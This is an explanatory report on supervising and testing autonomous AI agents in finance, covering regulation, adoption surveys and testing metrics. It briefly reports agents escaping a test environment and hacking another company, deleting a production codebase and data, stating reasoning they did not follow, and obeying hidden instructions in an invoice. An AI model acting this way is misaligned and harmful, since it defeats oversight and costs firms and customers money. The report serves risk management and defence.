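# Governing autonomous AI agents: testing, monitoring and cascading failure

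## What AI agents are and why they are hard to supervise

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and acting through software tools, with limited human involvement. Most current agents run on a language model, which is software that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. While a chatbot uses the model only to answer questions, an agent can use it to look up a customer's file, write to a supplier, change a database or send money, and the model chooses the order of the steps. Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. Regulators, standards bodies and industry groups have responded with proposals for testing, monitoring, limiting and stopping agents, though much of this is non-binding advice.

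AI agents have no settled definition. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, declines to offer one because the systems change too fast, and instead lists five features: autonomy, tool use, action over many steps, influence on their surroundings, and adaptability. In its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, stresses complex and extended tasks that a system carries out with limited human oversight. The account in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) is more useful for supervision because it describes a loop in which the system receives a goal, breaks it into sub-tasks, calls tools, observes the results and revises its approach.

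### One invoice, step by step

In an invented example, a bank uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, checks them against purchase orders and instructs about 10,000 payments a day.

An AI agent receives an invoice for $18,400 from a furniture supplier. Its goal, which staff fixed when they set it up, is to pay valid invoices by their due date. The agent's language model drafts a plan to find the matching purchase order, confirm that the goods arrived, and pay. The agent queries the purchasing database for the order number on the invoice. This query is a tool call, which is a single use of outside software by an agent. The order is for $16,900, so the model revises the plan to include a search for later changes to the order. Two more tool calls find an amendment, in which a manager added four chairs, and a delivery note that covers them. The figures now agree,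 so the agent makes a fourth and final tool call, which instructs the payment system to send $18,400 to the supplier's account.

Staff never told the agent to look for an amendment. Simpler invoice software would have stopped at the mismatch and put the invoice in somebody's queue, so the bank is paying for the agent's freedom to choose its own next step. That freedom would also let the agent accept a forged amendment or treat a $1,500 gap as close enough.

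To find out afterwards which of these happened, the bank needs an action record, which is the log of an agent's steps, tool calls and results during one task. For this invoice, it would contain the original plan, the revision, and four tool calls with their results. The bank might also divide the work among three agents, with one reading invoices, one matching them to orders and one instructing payments. This would be a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents pass information or tasks to one another. An investigator would then have to combine several action records to trace one invoice.

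### Why checking a model does not settle what an agent will do

Banks have long experience with a simpler kind of system. A credit-scoring model takes in facts about a loan applicant and returns one output, such as a probability of default. Developers train it on past customers whose outcomes they know, and the bank can later compare its predictions with what new borrowers did. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, roughly 30 of them should have defaulted. This comparison takes months or years, and the bank never learns how the applicants it refused would have behaved. Still, the Financial Stability Board calls this kind of assessment conceptually straightforward because the bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones.

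A supervisor cannot judge an agent by a single comparison of this kind. Suppose the invoice agent had paid the correct amount, $18,400, without looking at the delivery note. It would still have skipped a check that matters for some other invoices. A reviewer therefore has to assess both whether the agent reached its goal and whether its actions along the way were appropriate. The Financial Stability Board describes how to do this as "a live area of research".

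Banks would naturally turn to model risk management, the practices they use to validate, monitor and govern their quantitative models. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. Typically, people independent of the developers examine a model's data and method, test it on cases that were not used to build it, and approve it for a stated purpose. The bank then monitors whether the model still performs well. United States regulators revised their guidance on model risk management in April 2026.

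All this works best when the system that runs is the one the validators approved, but several parts of an agent can change. A language model is also probabilistic, so the same invoice may lead to different steps on different days. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of a firm that pairs an agent with a language model for routine operational tasks. If the model produces a faulty output, the agent might duplicate a task, perform tasks in the wrong order or try to work outside its permitted range. The firm bars the agent from all financial transactions until it has done more testing, whereas the invoice agent in the illustration already carries them out.

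What an agent does also depends on the tools and permissions that surround the model. If a model that can only read invoices misreads a total, it produces a wrong note for a clerk, but if it also has access to the payment system, the same error results in a wrong payment. Outside suppliers may also change the model underneath a product without adequate notice to the firms that use it. Validating the language model is still worthwhile because the bank can learn how often it misreads a total, but this doesn't establish what the agent will do next.

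### Four sources of difficulty

An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them, according to the Financial Stability Board. An industry leader whom Mohanty interviewed expressed the harm as "the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps" in the chain. If each of *n* steps goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *n* × *p* when errors are rare. Suppose the illustrative agent handles 10,000 invoices a day, takes 20 steps per invoice and errs once in 10,000 steps. About 0.2% of invoices then contain an error, or 20 a day. At one error in 1,000 steps, the figure is close to 200. These estimates are rough because real errors are not independent. An agent may catch its own slip at a later check, or a misread supplier name may spoil every step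 that follows. Still, they show how a tiny failure rate per step can leave an accounts department with many errors to correct. A person could not realistically watch every step, since 10,000 payments over an eight-hour day come to about one every three seconds, each with 20 steps behind it.

Some actions cannot be undone. A payment to a fraudster's account takes effect at once, and the money may have moved on by the time the bank notices, whereas there is often time to correct a wrong credit score before it affects a decision. The Financial Stability Board warns that people may find it difficult or impossible to override or remedy what an agent has done. The evidence is still partly anecdotal. One executive told Mohanty about agents that had erroneously deleted an entire production codebase, the software on which a company runs its live services. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in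 Financial Services* (2026), a trade report on the final version of the Board's practices, describes tests at a large life insurer in which testers could manipulate agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. These cases show that agents will attempt destructive actions, but not how often. Even a low rate matters for a payment agent, because a control that works only after the money has left comes too late.

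The reasoning behind an action is also hard to inspect, even with a complete action record. The record for the furniture invoice would show that the agent fetched the amendment and then paid, but not whether the model had weighed the amendment properly or would have paid anyway. Staff can prompt a language model to explain its reasoning, but the Financial Stability Board points to research in which models described one set of steps and may have used another. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Board's final guidance, published in October 2026, removed the June draft's suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change was sensible, because a manager who sees a clerk handle a tricky invoice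 well can reasonably expect good sense on the next one. The same inference is much weaker for an agent, which might meet a goal of paying on time by skipping the slowest check.

An agent's usefulness also depends on its connections to other systems. The invoice agent needs the bank's email, purchasing database, supplier records and payment system. Each of these can give the agent false information, and each can be harmed if the agent malfunctions or an attacker takes control of it. If the agent saves a wrong account number to a supplier's record, the error can affect next month's payments and any other system that reads the record. The Financial Stability Board adds that agents working together may interact in ways nobody anticipated, even if none of them is under attack. Limits on an agent's connections can also fail. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment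 and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The Express Tribune lists the incident among those that have worried policymakers.

### How widely financial firms use agents

A Reuters story about the June draft, published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, said that 52% of financial-sector respondents to a Cambridge survey reported active adoption of agentic AI, the industry's usual term for agents. The survey, which was used for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance report of April 2026, ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew 628 responses. The 52% covers only the 352 financial firms that responded, of which 203 were fintechs (technology-led financial companies) and 149 were traditional institutions. The other respondents were AI vendors and regulators.

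The 52% includes firms that were only piloting agents. Of the firms surveyed, 29% were at the pilot stage and 23% had reached "scaling" or "transforming", the survey's two most advanced stages. Fintechs were more likely than traditional institutions to report some adoption (57% against 45%), but most of that gap comes from pilots, since the shares beyond the pilot stage were 25% and 23%.

Even the 23% figure calls for caution. Participation was voluntary, firms assessed their own progress, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance acknowledges that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. The sample also leans towards small firms, with 37% having no more than 50 employees and only 19 firms having more than 50,000. It therefore gives a poor picture of the largest banks. Since there is no agreed definition of an agent, two firms that gave the same answer may have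 had different systems in mind.

A second survey, by the chip maker NVIDIA, gives some support to the lower figure. It found that 42% of financial institutions were using or assessing agents and 21% had put them into production, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the technology. Its 42% is also not comparable with the 52%, because "assessing" is a looser test than running a pilot. The figures for more advanced use are closer. Somewhat more than a fifth of the firms that answer such surveys seem to have had agents in real use around the start of 2026, and the share has probably grown since. Regulators were behind the firms they oversee, with 28% of those in the Cambridge survey reporting that they were at least piloting agents.

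Neither survey's headline figure measures how much authority the agents have. One large international bank in the Financial Stability Board draft uses an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to intercept them. The agent has helped to create or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the bank credits it with contributing to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses between the first half of its 2025 financial year and the same period of 2026. But the bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* also describes agents in payment workflows at major banks, which is closer to the invented invoice agent. An agent that drafts a payment for a clerk and an agent that sends the money would both count as adoption, though the clerk can correct a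 bad draft in a few minutes, while a payment sent by mistake may cost the bank the whole sum.

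## Who issues recommendations on AI agents and what force they have

A bank that lets an AI agent send payments can find extensive published advice on controlling it from legislatures, financial supervisors, standards bodies and groups of security specialists. Much of this advice overlaps, but the penalties for ignoring it range from none to a fine in the tens of millions of euros.

### What happens to a firm that ignores the advice

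Binding law comes from a legislature, or from a regulator that the legislature has authorized to make rules. A breach alone allows the authorities to fine a firm or order it to stop using a system. Fines for practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits outright reach 35 million euros or 7% of global turnover, according to *How does the EU AI Act apply to AI agents*, a guide by the technology vendor Sage IT. Other breaches carry lower maximum fines.

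A supervisory expectation is a practice that a regulator expects of firms and checks for, but that is not a legal rule. Supervisors normally cannot fine a bank just for departing from one, but they can record the gap as a weakness at the next inspection and ask for a plan to fix it. If the bank does little, they may conclude that it manages its risks badly, and banking law generally lets them act on that conclusion. If the bank in the invented example kept no action records for its invoice agent, an examiner would want to know how it would trace a wrong payment of $18,400, even if no statute required the records.

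No authority checks whether a firm complies with a voluntary standard. A firm that ignores one may miss out on a certificate or lose a customer whose contracts require it. But if a law refers to the standard, following it becomes a convenient way to show compliance with that law. Industry guides have the least force. A bank that ignores one faces no direct penalty, although after a loss an insurer or a claimant's lawyer might ask why the bank overlooked a well-known type of attack.

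### The EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a firm's obligations depend mainly on what an AI system is for. The Act bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones such as credit assessment, and requires transparency towards people who interact with certain other systems. These obligations fall on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it.

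In July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk AI, which would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses whose start date was postponed by sixteen months.

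The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to finish the technical standards that go with the Act, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A provider that follows a published standard will get a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities start by assuming it has complied.

The rest of the Act has gone ahead. The European Commission (2026) announced that most of the rules, and its own enforcement powers, would apply from 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amending law gives the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, a larger enforcement role. The law also adds two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

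| Date | What applies from then | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions; duty to promote AI literacy | Data Protection Report |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models | Sage IT |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement powers for the Commission and national authorities | European Commission |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | AKOS |
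| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including credit assessment | National Law Review |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI embedded in regulated products | Data Protection Report |

The Act does not define an AI agent, which caused some doubt about whether it covered agents at all. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked the Commission for clarity, warning that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture what agents do autonomously. The Commission has since confirmed in its official FAQ that the Act does apply. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note by the law firm ECIJA, gives the reasoning. An agent typically combines at least one general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many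 different tasks, with some form of interface, and the combination meets the definition of an AI system.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as able to take in information from its environment and act in ways that may affect that environment. The illustrative invoice agent clearly fits this description. But the Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage", and a court could read the Act differently.

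The Act also regulates agents through the companies that develop the underlying models. A model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this in more detail. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief by Nugteren from the Canadian research institute Mila, points out that under the code, developers evaluate whether their models tend to collude or coordinate badly, and work on techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents. These duties fall on the developer, so a bank that buys the model benefits from them but does not have to carry them out.

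The Act would require little for the invoice agent. Paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the bank would probably escape the high-risk duties even after December 2027, unless it also let the agent assess loan applicants. If the agent emails a clerk at the furniture company about a missing order number, its provider must have designed it so that the clerk knows she is dealing with AI. If the agent only queries a purchasing database, no notice is needed. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from the industry foundation AAIF, says the rule excludes agents that interact only with other machines. The Act concentrates on decisions about people, and other laws mostly cover the danger that an agent will send money to a fraudster.

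Some of that law already applies. Adam Leon Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists the EU's digital resilience rules for the financial sector, which have applied since January 2025. It also lists a revised directive that makes producers strictly liable for defective AI systems from late 2026, so an injured person need not prove the producer was careless.

The United States has no comparable federal statute, though some states have acted. A Colorado law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a joint letter from two bank trade bodies, the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers. The law will require developers to give their customers technical documentation. It will also require firms that use the technology for consequential decisions to notify consumers, keep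 records and offer meaningful human review on request. Like the EU's high-risk rules, the law would more readily apply to an agent that turns down borrowers than to one that pays invoices.

### Voluntary frameworks and standards

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The agency advises organisations in any sector to limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people accountable for it, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The framework carries no penalties of its own, but firms remain answerable under ordinary Singapore law for harm their agents cause. The country's financial regulator has separate guidance for banks.

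In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance but does not regulate firms. Its AI Risk Management Framework covers all kinds of AI and dates from January 2023, before agents were common. In February 2026 a NIST centre began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers the security and identity of agents and the protocols that connect them to other systems. Banks have nothing to comply with until the initiative produces standards. Researchers elsewhere have tried to provide guidance in the meantime. Nugteren cites a 2026 risk-management profile for agentic AI from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley.

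The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards published a firmer set of recommendations, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and internal reviews, and a firm can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets them. A related standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on AI risk. Neither is specific to agents. A certificate would show that the invented bank has a process for deciding what its invoice agent may do, but not that the agent pays the right supplier. Nor would it create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, since only standards that the EU lists in its Official Journal have that effect.

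The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of security specialists, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list describes ten kinds of attack or failure, including hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and triggering failures that spread between agents. It has no legal force and nobody certifies firms against it, but it is probably more useful than the ISO standards to an engineer building the invoice agent, because it describes what an attacker might try.

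### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

Unlike these documents, the 12 sound practices from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are written mainly for finance. The FSB published them in draft on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. It has no power to make law, and its decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations".

The first four practices apply to the whole organisation and cover the board's strategy and oversight, clear accountability, a framework for managing AI risk, and the ability to adapt as the technology changes. The other eight follow a particular use of AI from conception to retirement: assessing its risk, selecting the technology, governing data, explaining outputs, managing performance, overseeing the system, protecting it from cyber attack and managing outside suppliers. For the invoice agent, the bank would first ask how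 much harm a wrong payment could do, and the answer would influence most of the later steps. It would also need a plan for when its supplier changes the underlying model.

In the draft, the Financial Stability Board called the practices a "menu" and said it did not intend to set an international standard or impose a prescriptive approach. Firms should apply them in proportion to their size, complexity and connections, and to the importance of the task. A small lender could use only the practices relevant to it, or modify them. Boards and senior managers are "strongly encouraged" to refer to the list, but following it does not excuse a firm from complying with local law.

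The FSB gave respondents six weeks to answer seven questions, including whether the voluntary practices dealt adequately with agentic AI. It received more than 120 responses. Respondents included JPMorgan Chase, Visa, the Bank of Russia, many small AI vendors and some private individuals. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote its own voluntary framework, also replied.

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. It called for closer human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, The Express Tribune reported. The revisions also covered documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT. The 12 practices remain voluntary, and the FSB plans to update them as the technology develops.

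In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published an AI Supervisory Toolkit. The toolkit is for supervisors, whereas the FSB wrote its practices for firms. IOSCO has no power to bind a bank or broker directly either. The toolkit would affect a firm later, when its national regulator uses it to decide what to ask. IOSCO has said it will now look at industry practice in governance, disclosure, and the recording and reporting of AI systems in capital markets.

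### Should the practices become binding?

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) represents large financial firms through trade associations in Europe, Asia and the United States. It supports the 12 practices, but GFMA (2026) argued in its July response that practices and case studies "should not be transposed into prescriptive supervisory expectations". The draft mentions dedicated tools for keeping an inventory of AI systems and particular catalogues of cyber threats, including an older OWASP list on machine learning. GFMA asked the FSB to present even these details clearly as examples, because an examiner might otherwise ask why a bank had done things differently from a case study.

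This worry is reasonable, given who wrote the practices. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee responsible for them. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of Singapore's financial regulator, leads the workstream on AI, as Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* noted. Officials who agreed on the practices together are likely to have them in mind when they inspect banks at home. Skadden's note to clients, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), predicts that they are "likely to influence supervisory practice". The prediction is plausible, although law firms like Skadden sell advice on such matters.

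Detailed rules on agents would also become outdated quickly. If a national regulator had copied the FSB's short-lived "synthetic employees" wording into a binding rule, banks might have spent months designing personnel controls for software before anyone could repeal it. The EU's experience supports this, since it had to postpone its high-risk duties while the supporting standards were unfinished.

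Rules also differ between countries, and GFMA says its members that operate internationally already face conflicting requirements, even over basic definitions. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers add that strict rules for banks alone could push business towards less regulated competitors. They argue that if AI threatens the wider system, regulators should cover critical infrastructure generally. They also warn that inflexible checklists would draw risk managers away from more important work. Most of this is the industry's own account of burdens it wants to avoid, but a rule that only moved lending from banks to lightly supervised fintechs would not be worthwhile.

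The industry group GFMA argues that banks often lack the bargaining power to make an AI supplier disclose how its model works, so they cannot fully control risks deep in the supply chain. This is a good reason not to hold banks responsible for things they cannot see, but it is also a reason to place duties on suppliers, as the EU has done with developers of general-purpose models.

Two public-interest groups want more than voluntary practices. One of them, Finance Watch, campaigns for financial reform in Europe. Its *Response to Consultation* argues that voluntary adoption "will be insufficient" to protect consumers and financial stability. The group wants the FSB and national authorities to develop regulatory and supervisory standards that countries would then write into law. It reasons that financial regulation relies on tracing a decision to its cause and holding someone responsible, while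 AI systems draw conclusions from correlations and may offer no clear explanation. This is a serious problem for accountability, but it does not by itself show that legislation would work better than close supervision, because a statute cannot make an opaque model explainable.

Better Markets' *Response to Consultation* makes the better argument, which is about incentives. Better Markets, an American non-profit that favours stricter financial regulation, observes that some AI risks fall mainly on people outside the firm. A discriminatory model harms the borrowers it rejects, and the whole market suffers if many firms' systems react to a shock in the same way. A firm that can choose which practices to adopt, and has a commercial reason to move fast, may pick the ones it already follows. Better Markets also points out that the revised American guidance on model risk management excludes generative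 and agentic AI, so some of the most autonomous systems have the least coverage.

Better Markets supports its argument with a July 2025 settlement. A student-loan lender paid $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general after its AI model produced discriminatory outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The model had used the default rates of applicants' colleges as an input. The settlement is good evidence that a lender's self-interest does not always protect its customers. It also shows an authority acting under existing law rather than special rules on AI. The model scored applicants and was not an agent. Nobody can yet compare how agents behave under binding and voluntary regimes, because the EU's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

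The number of respondents on each side is a poor guide to which side is right. Better Markets complains that consultations like this one attract mostly the regulated industry and its suppliers, and most respondents on the FSB's list do come from those groups. UK Finance (2026), which represents British banks, backed the FSB's approach and proposed no additional requirements. ICMA (2026), a capital markets trade body, asked for proportionate oversight.

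The two sides are closer in substance than their language suggests. Better Markets accepts that the practices should focus on outcomes and stay neutral about technology. It wants national authorities to turn them into "supervisory expectations with teeth", with a named senior person accountable for every high-risk use, even when nobody can explain a particular decision. GFMA wants firms to be free to choose their methods, but it also asks for clear firm-level accountability. A regulator could therefore require a bank to name the person who answers for an agent and let the bank choose its own inventory software. This would meet most of GFMA's objections, but it would not resolve the complaint about nonbank competitors unless the duty applied to them too.

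Better Markets would go further for agents that act on customers' money. It proposes a strong presumption against full autonomy, which a firm could overcome only with a documented justification and suitable controls. When the illustrative invoice agent pays a fraudster, the bank loses its own money and has a strong reason to improve the agent. If the same agent paid bills from customers' accounts, a customer could miss a rent payment while waiting for a refund, and the bank would bear only part of the harm. A binding duty would therefore add much more in the second case.

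## Testing an agent before it is deployed

A bank that lets an AI agent send money will want evidence beforehand, even if no rule requires it, that the agent stays within set limits. The bank first has to write those limits down. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft recommends that firms define which actions they prohibit and which need a person's approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact method. MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), backs the working draft, and Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

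Under their method, the bank's one claim about each agent is that it works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated types of action and under stated controls. They sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how easily they can be reversed. Reading a record is at the harmless end, while moving funds and creating further agents are near the harmful end. The bank lists the classes it permits and those it prohibits.

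In the invoice example, the agent's permitted list might include reading purchase orders, adding notes to the accounts system and paying suppliers already on file. The prohibited list might include changing a supplier's account number. A tester can check part of this without running any invoices. If the agent's login allows it to edit account numbers, the claim that it cannot change them is false, even if it has never done so.

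The claim covers the whole deployed system because checking the language model alone is not enough. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes its own standard for agents, told the Financial Stability Board that the system may include the agent's instructions, tools, permissions, memory and spending limits.

### Setting pass marks in advance

The Financial Stability Board recommends thresholds that separate acceptable results from those that call for investigation or point to a serious problem. Where possible, firms should set these thresholds before seeing any output, though the Board concedes that this may be harder for agents. Hsu and colleagues also want firms to set minimum results, which they call floors, before the first run. An agent that fails a floor can't be approved, however good its average is. The illustrative bank might accept that the agent sends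 3% of invoices to a clerk unnecessarily, but set a floor that the agent fails if it pays any account missing from the supplier file.

Setting the passing score before testing matters because a team that has spent a year building an agent, and then sees it score 97%, will be tempted to decide that 97% is enough. The Financial Stability Board draft describes a large bank that avoided this. The bank postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business because the model did not consistently outperform the simpler one already in use, and its training data did not represent the data it would meet in practice. The model was not an agent, but the bank had a fixed standard to judge it against, which was the existing model's performance.

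The draft lists several dimensions on which firms often set thresholds. The right-hand column applies them to the invented invoice agent.

| Dimension | What a tester would check |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the agent pays the right amount to the right supplier |
| Range of output | Whether repeated runs of a disputed invoice end in similar decisions or widely different ones |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with an invoice layout it has never met |
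| Stability | Whether the same invoice gets the same treatment on Monday and on Thursday |
| Stress testing | What the agent does with an invoice for $40 million, or with 50,000 invoices at once |

Most of these measures come from testing conventional models, so an agent could do well on all five and still skip a check it should have made.

### Running the tasks and grading them

Hsu and colleagues recommend running the tests in the firm's own environment, with a layer of software that controls which actions the agent can actually take. They also recommend reporting, with each result, how closely the test matched real use, including its data, access permissions and response times. The invoice agent would work on a copy of the purchasing database and supplier records, and with a dummy payment system that accepts instructions but sends no money.

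The bank would have to reset this copy after every run. Otherwise the first run might mark an invoice as paid and the second would face a different task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the usual reliability statistics require such a reset, because they assume that earlier attempts change nothing for later ones.

Besides ordinary invoices, a useful set of tasks includes the conditions that Hsu and colleagues suggest: difficult cases, requests just outside the agent's remit, broken tools, contradictory instructions, outdated data and slow responses from the people who are supposed to take over. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested some of these conditions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed field names and date formats, and reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning.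 Most models handled the broken tools and new formats well, but many were sensitive to the rewording. A bank should therefore test its agent on messages as suppliers write them, including typos.

The bank then has to grade both the result and the steps. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) shows why with agents that buy financial data. Checking only the valuation would miss an agent that valued a company correctly but paid twice for the same filing, and checking only the payment would miss one that paid the agreed price but used figures from the wrong market. On 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, the benchmark therefore compares settled payments with the sellers' quotes, what they delivered and the agent's expense report. These checks follow fixed rules, so nobody has to rely on the agent's account of what it spent.

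For the steps, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes a measure of coverage:

coverage = required checks that ran before their deadline ÷ all required checks

Suppose the illustrative bank requires three checks before each payment: the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier's account number. In a test of 100 invoices, the agent should make 300 checks. If the action records show 285, coverage is 95%. But if all 15 missing checks concerned delivery notes, the agent skipped that check on 15% of invoices. The bank should report coverage for each type of check separately so that high coverage on the easy checks doesn't hide such a gap. Coverage also measures only whether a check ran, so an agent that opened the delivery note and misread it would still get credit for the check.

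The answer key needs checking too. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. The agents' accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks. A bank that built its test from past invoices could introduce similar errors if it treated every payment its clerks made as correct.

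### Attacks, other agents and release in stages

Ordinary test cases do not show how an agent responds to someone trying to make it fail. The Financial Stability Board recommends red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. One firm described in the Board's draft used agents only for simple operational tasks and repeatedly tested everything they were allowed to do. Its reviewers also tried to make the agents take forbidden actions, such as trying to access financial accounts. AIUC would also have testers try to extract restricted data and check whether staff can recover after something goes wrong.

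Testers could send the invoice agent an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a different account. If the agent obeys once in 50 attempts, a fraudster who sends 50 such invoices can expect about one to work. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to security, because attackers choose their cases and can repeat any that work. A clean result from a red team is also limited evidence of security, because it covers only the attacks the team thought of.

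It helps if the testers did not build the agent. AIUC wants a separate team to challenge the test plan and its thresholds, with outside assessors where the firm lacks the skills or independence. AIUC publishes a standard, so it has an interest in demand for such work. Hsu and colleagues label an agent's record according to whether the firm only described its controls, tested them itself or had an independent assessor test them.

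If an agent will work with others, the bank should test them together. The Financial Stability Board recommends doing this before and after deployment. Hsu and colleagues explain that a group of agents may do something that none of its members can do alone. For example, one might retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it. In the three-agent version of the invoice example, testers could give the agent that reads invoices a wrong total and see whether the agent that sends payments would still pay it. Testing the payment agent alone would show only how it handles correct information.

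The last step is a gradual release. The Financial Stability Board suggests limiting an agent's contact with outside systems until the firm is confident the agent can use them safely. Rabanser and colleagues propose requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its test environment. The bank in our example might begin by letting the agent draft payments for clerks to send. It could then let the agent send payments below $500 to long-standing suppliers, and raise the limit only if the results stayed above a threshold set beforehand.

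The AI company Anthropic carried out a new 24-hour review of its Claude Mythos Preview model's behaviour before letting staff use the model more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute concludes that testing before deployment remains necessary but that firms should rely more on staged release and on monitoring agents while they work.

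Approval also has to lapse when the agent changes. AIUC lists changes that should lead to a new assessment, including a new model version, different instructions, an extra tool or a higher transaction limit. If a firm can show that the rest of the agent is unchanged, AIUC prefers to retest only the affected parts. That is sensible for a new transaction limit, but harder to justify for a new language model, which could alter any step the agent takes.

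### What a pass rate means

Suppose the illustrative invoice agent handles an invoice correctly 90% of the time. If each attempt is independent, the chance that it gets eight in a row right is 0.9^8, or about 43%. A demonstration with one invoice would probably go well, even though the agent would almost certainly make a mistake during a morning's work.

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can try several drafts and keep the best. Pass^*k* is the right measure for an agent that makes payments, because a wrong payment does harm even if the others are correct.

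Testers can estimate both from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives these formulas, in which C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

There are 28 ways to pick two of eight attempts. If six of the eight succeeded, both attempts succeeded in 15 of those pairs, so pass^2 is 54%. Both failed in only one pair, so pass@2 is 96%. The same eight runs could be used to promote the agent or to justify not deploying it, depending on which metric is reported.

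An average score across many kinds of task doesn't show whether an agent's failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds. Suppose two invoice agents both score 90%. One fails a tenth of the time on every kind of invoice. The other always fails on one kind in ten, such as invoices in foreign currencies, and always succeeds on the rest. Over eight attempts at each kind, the first agent would get all eight right for about 43% of the kinds and the second for 90%. The second is far easier to manage because the bank can send foreign-currency invoices to a clerk.

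Rabanser and colleagues measure this with a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

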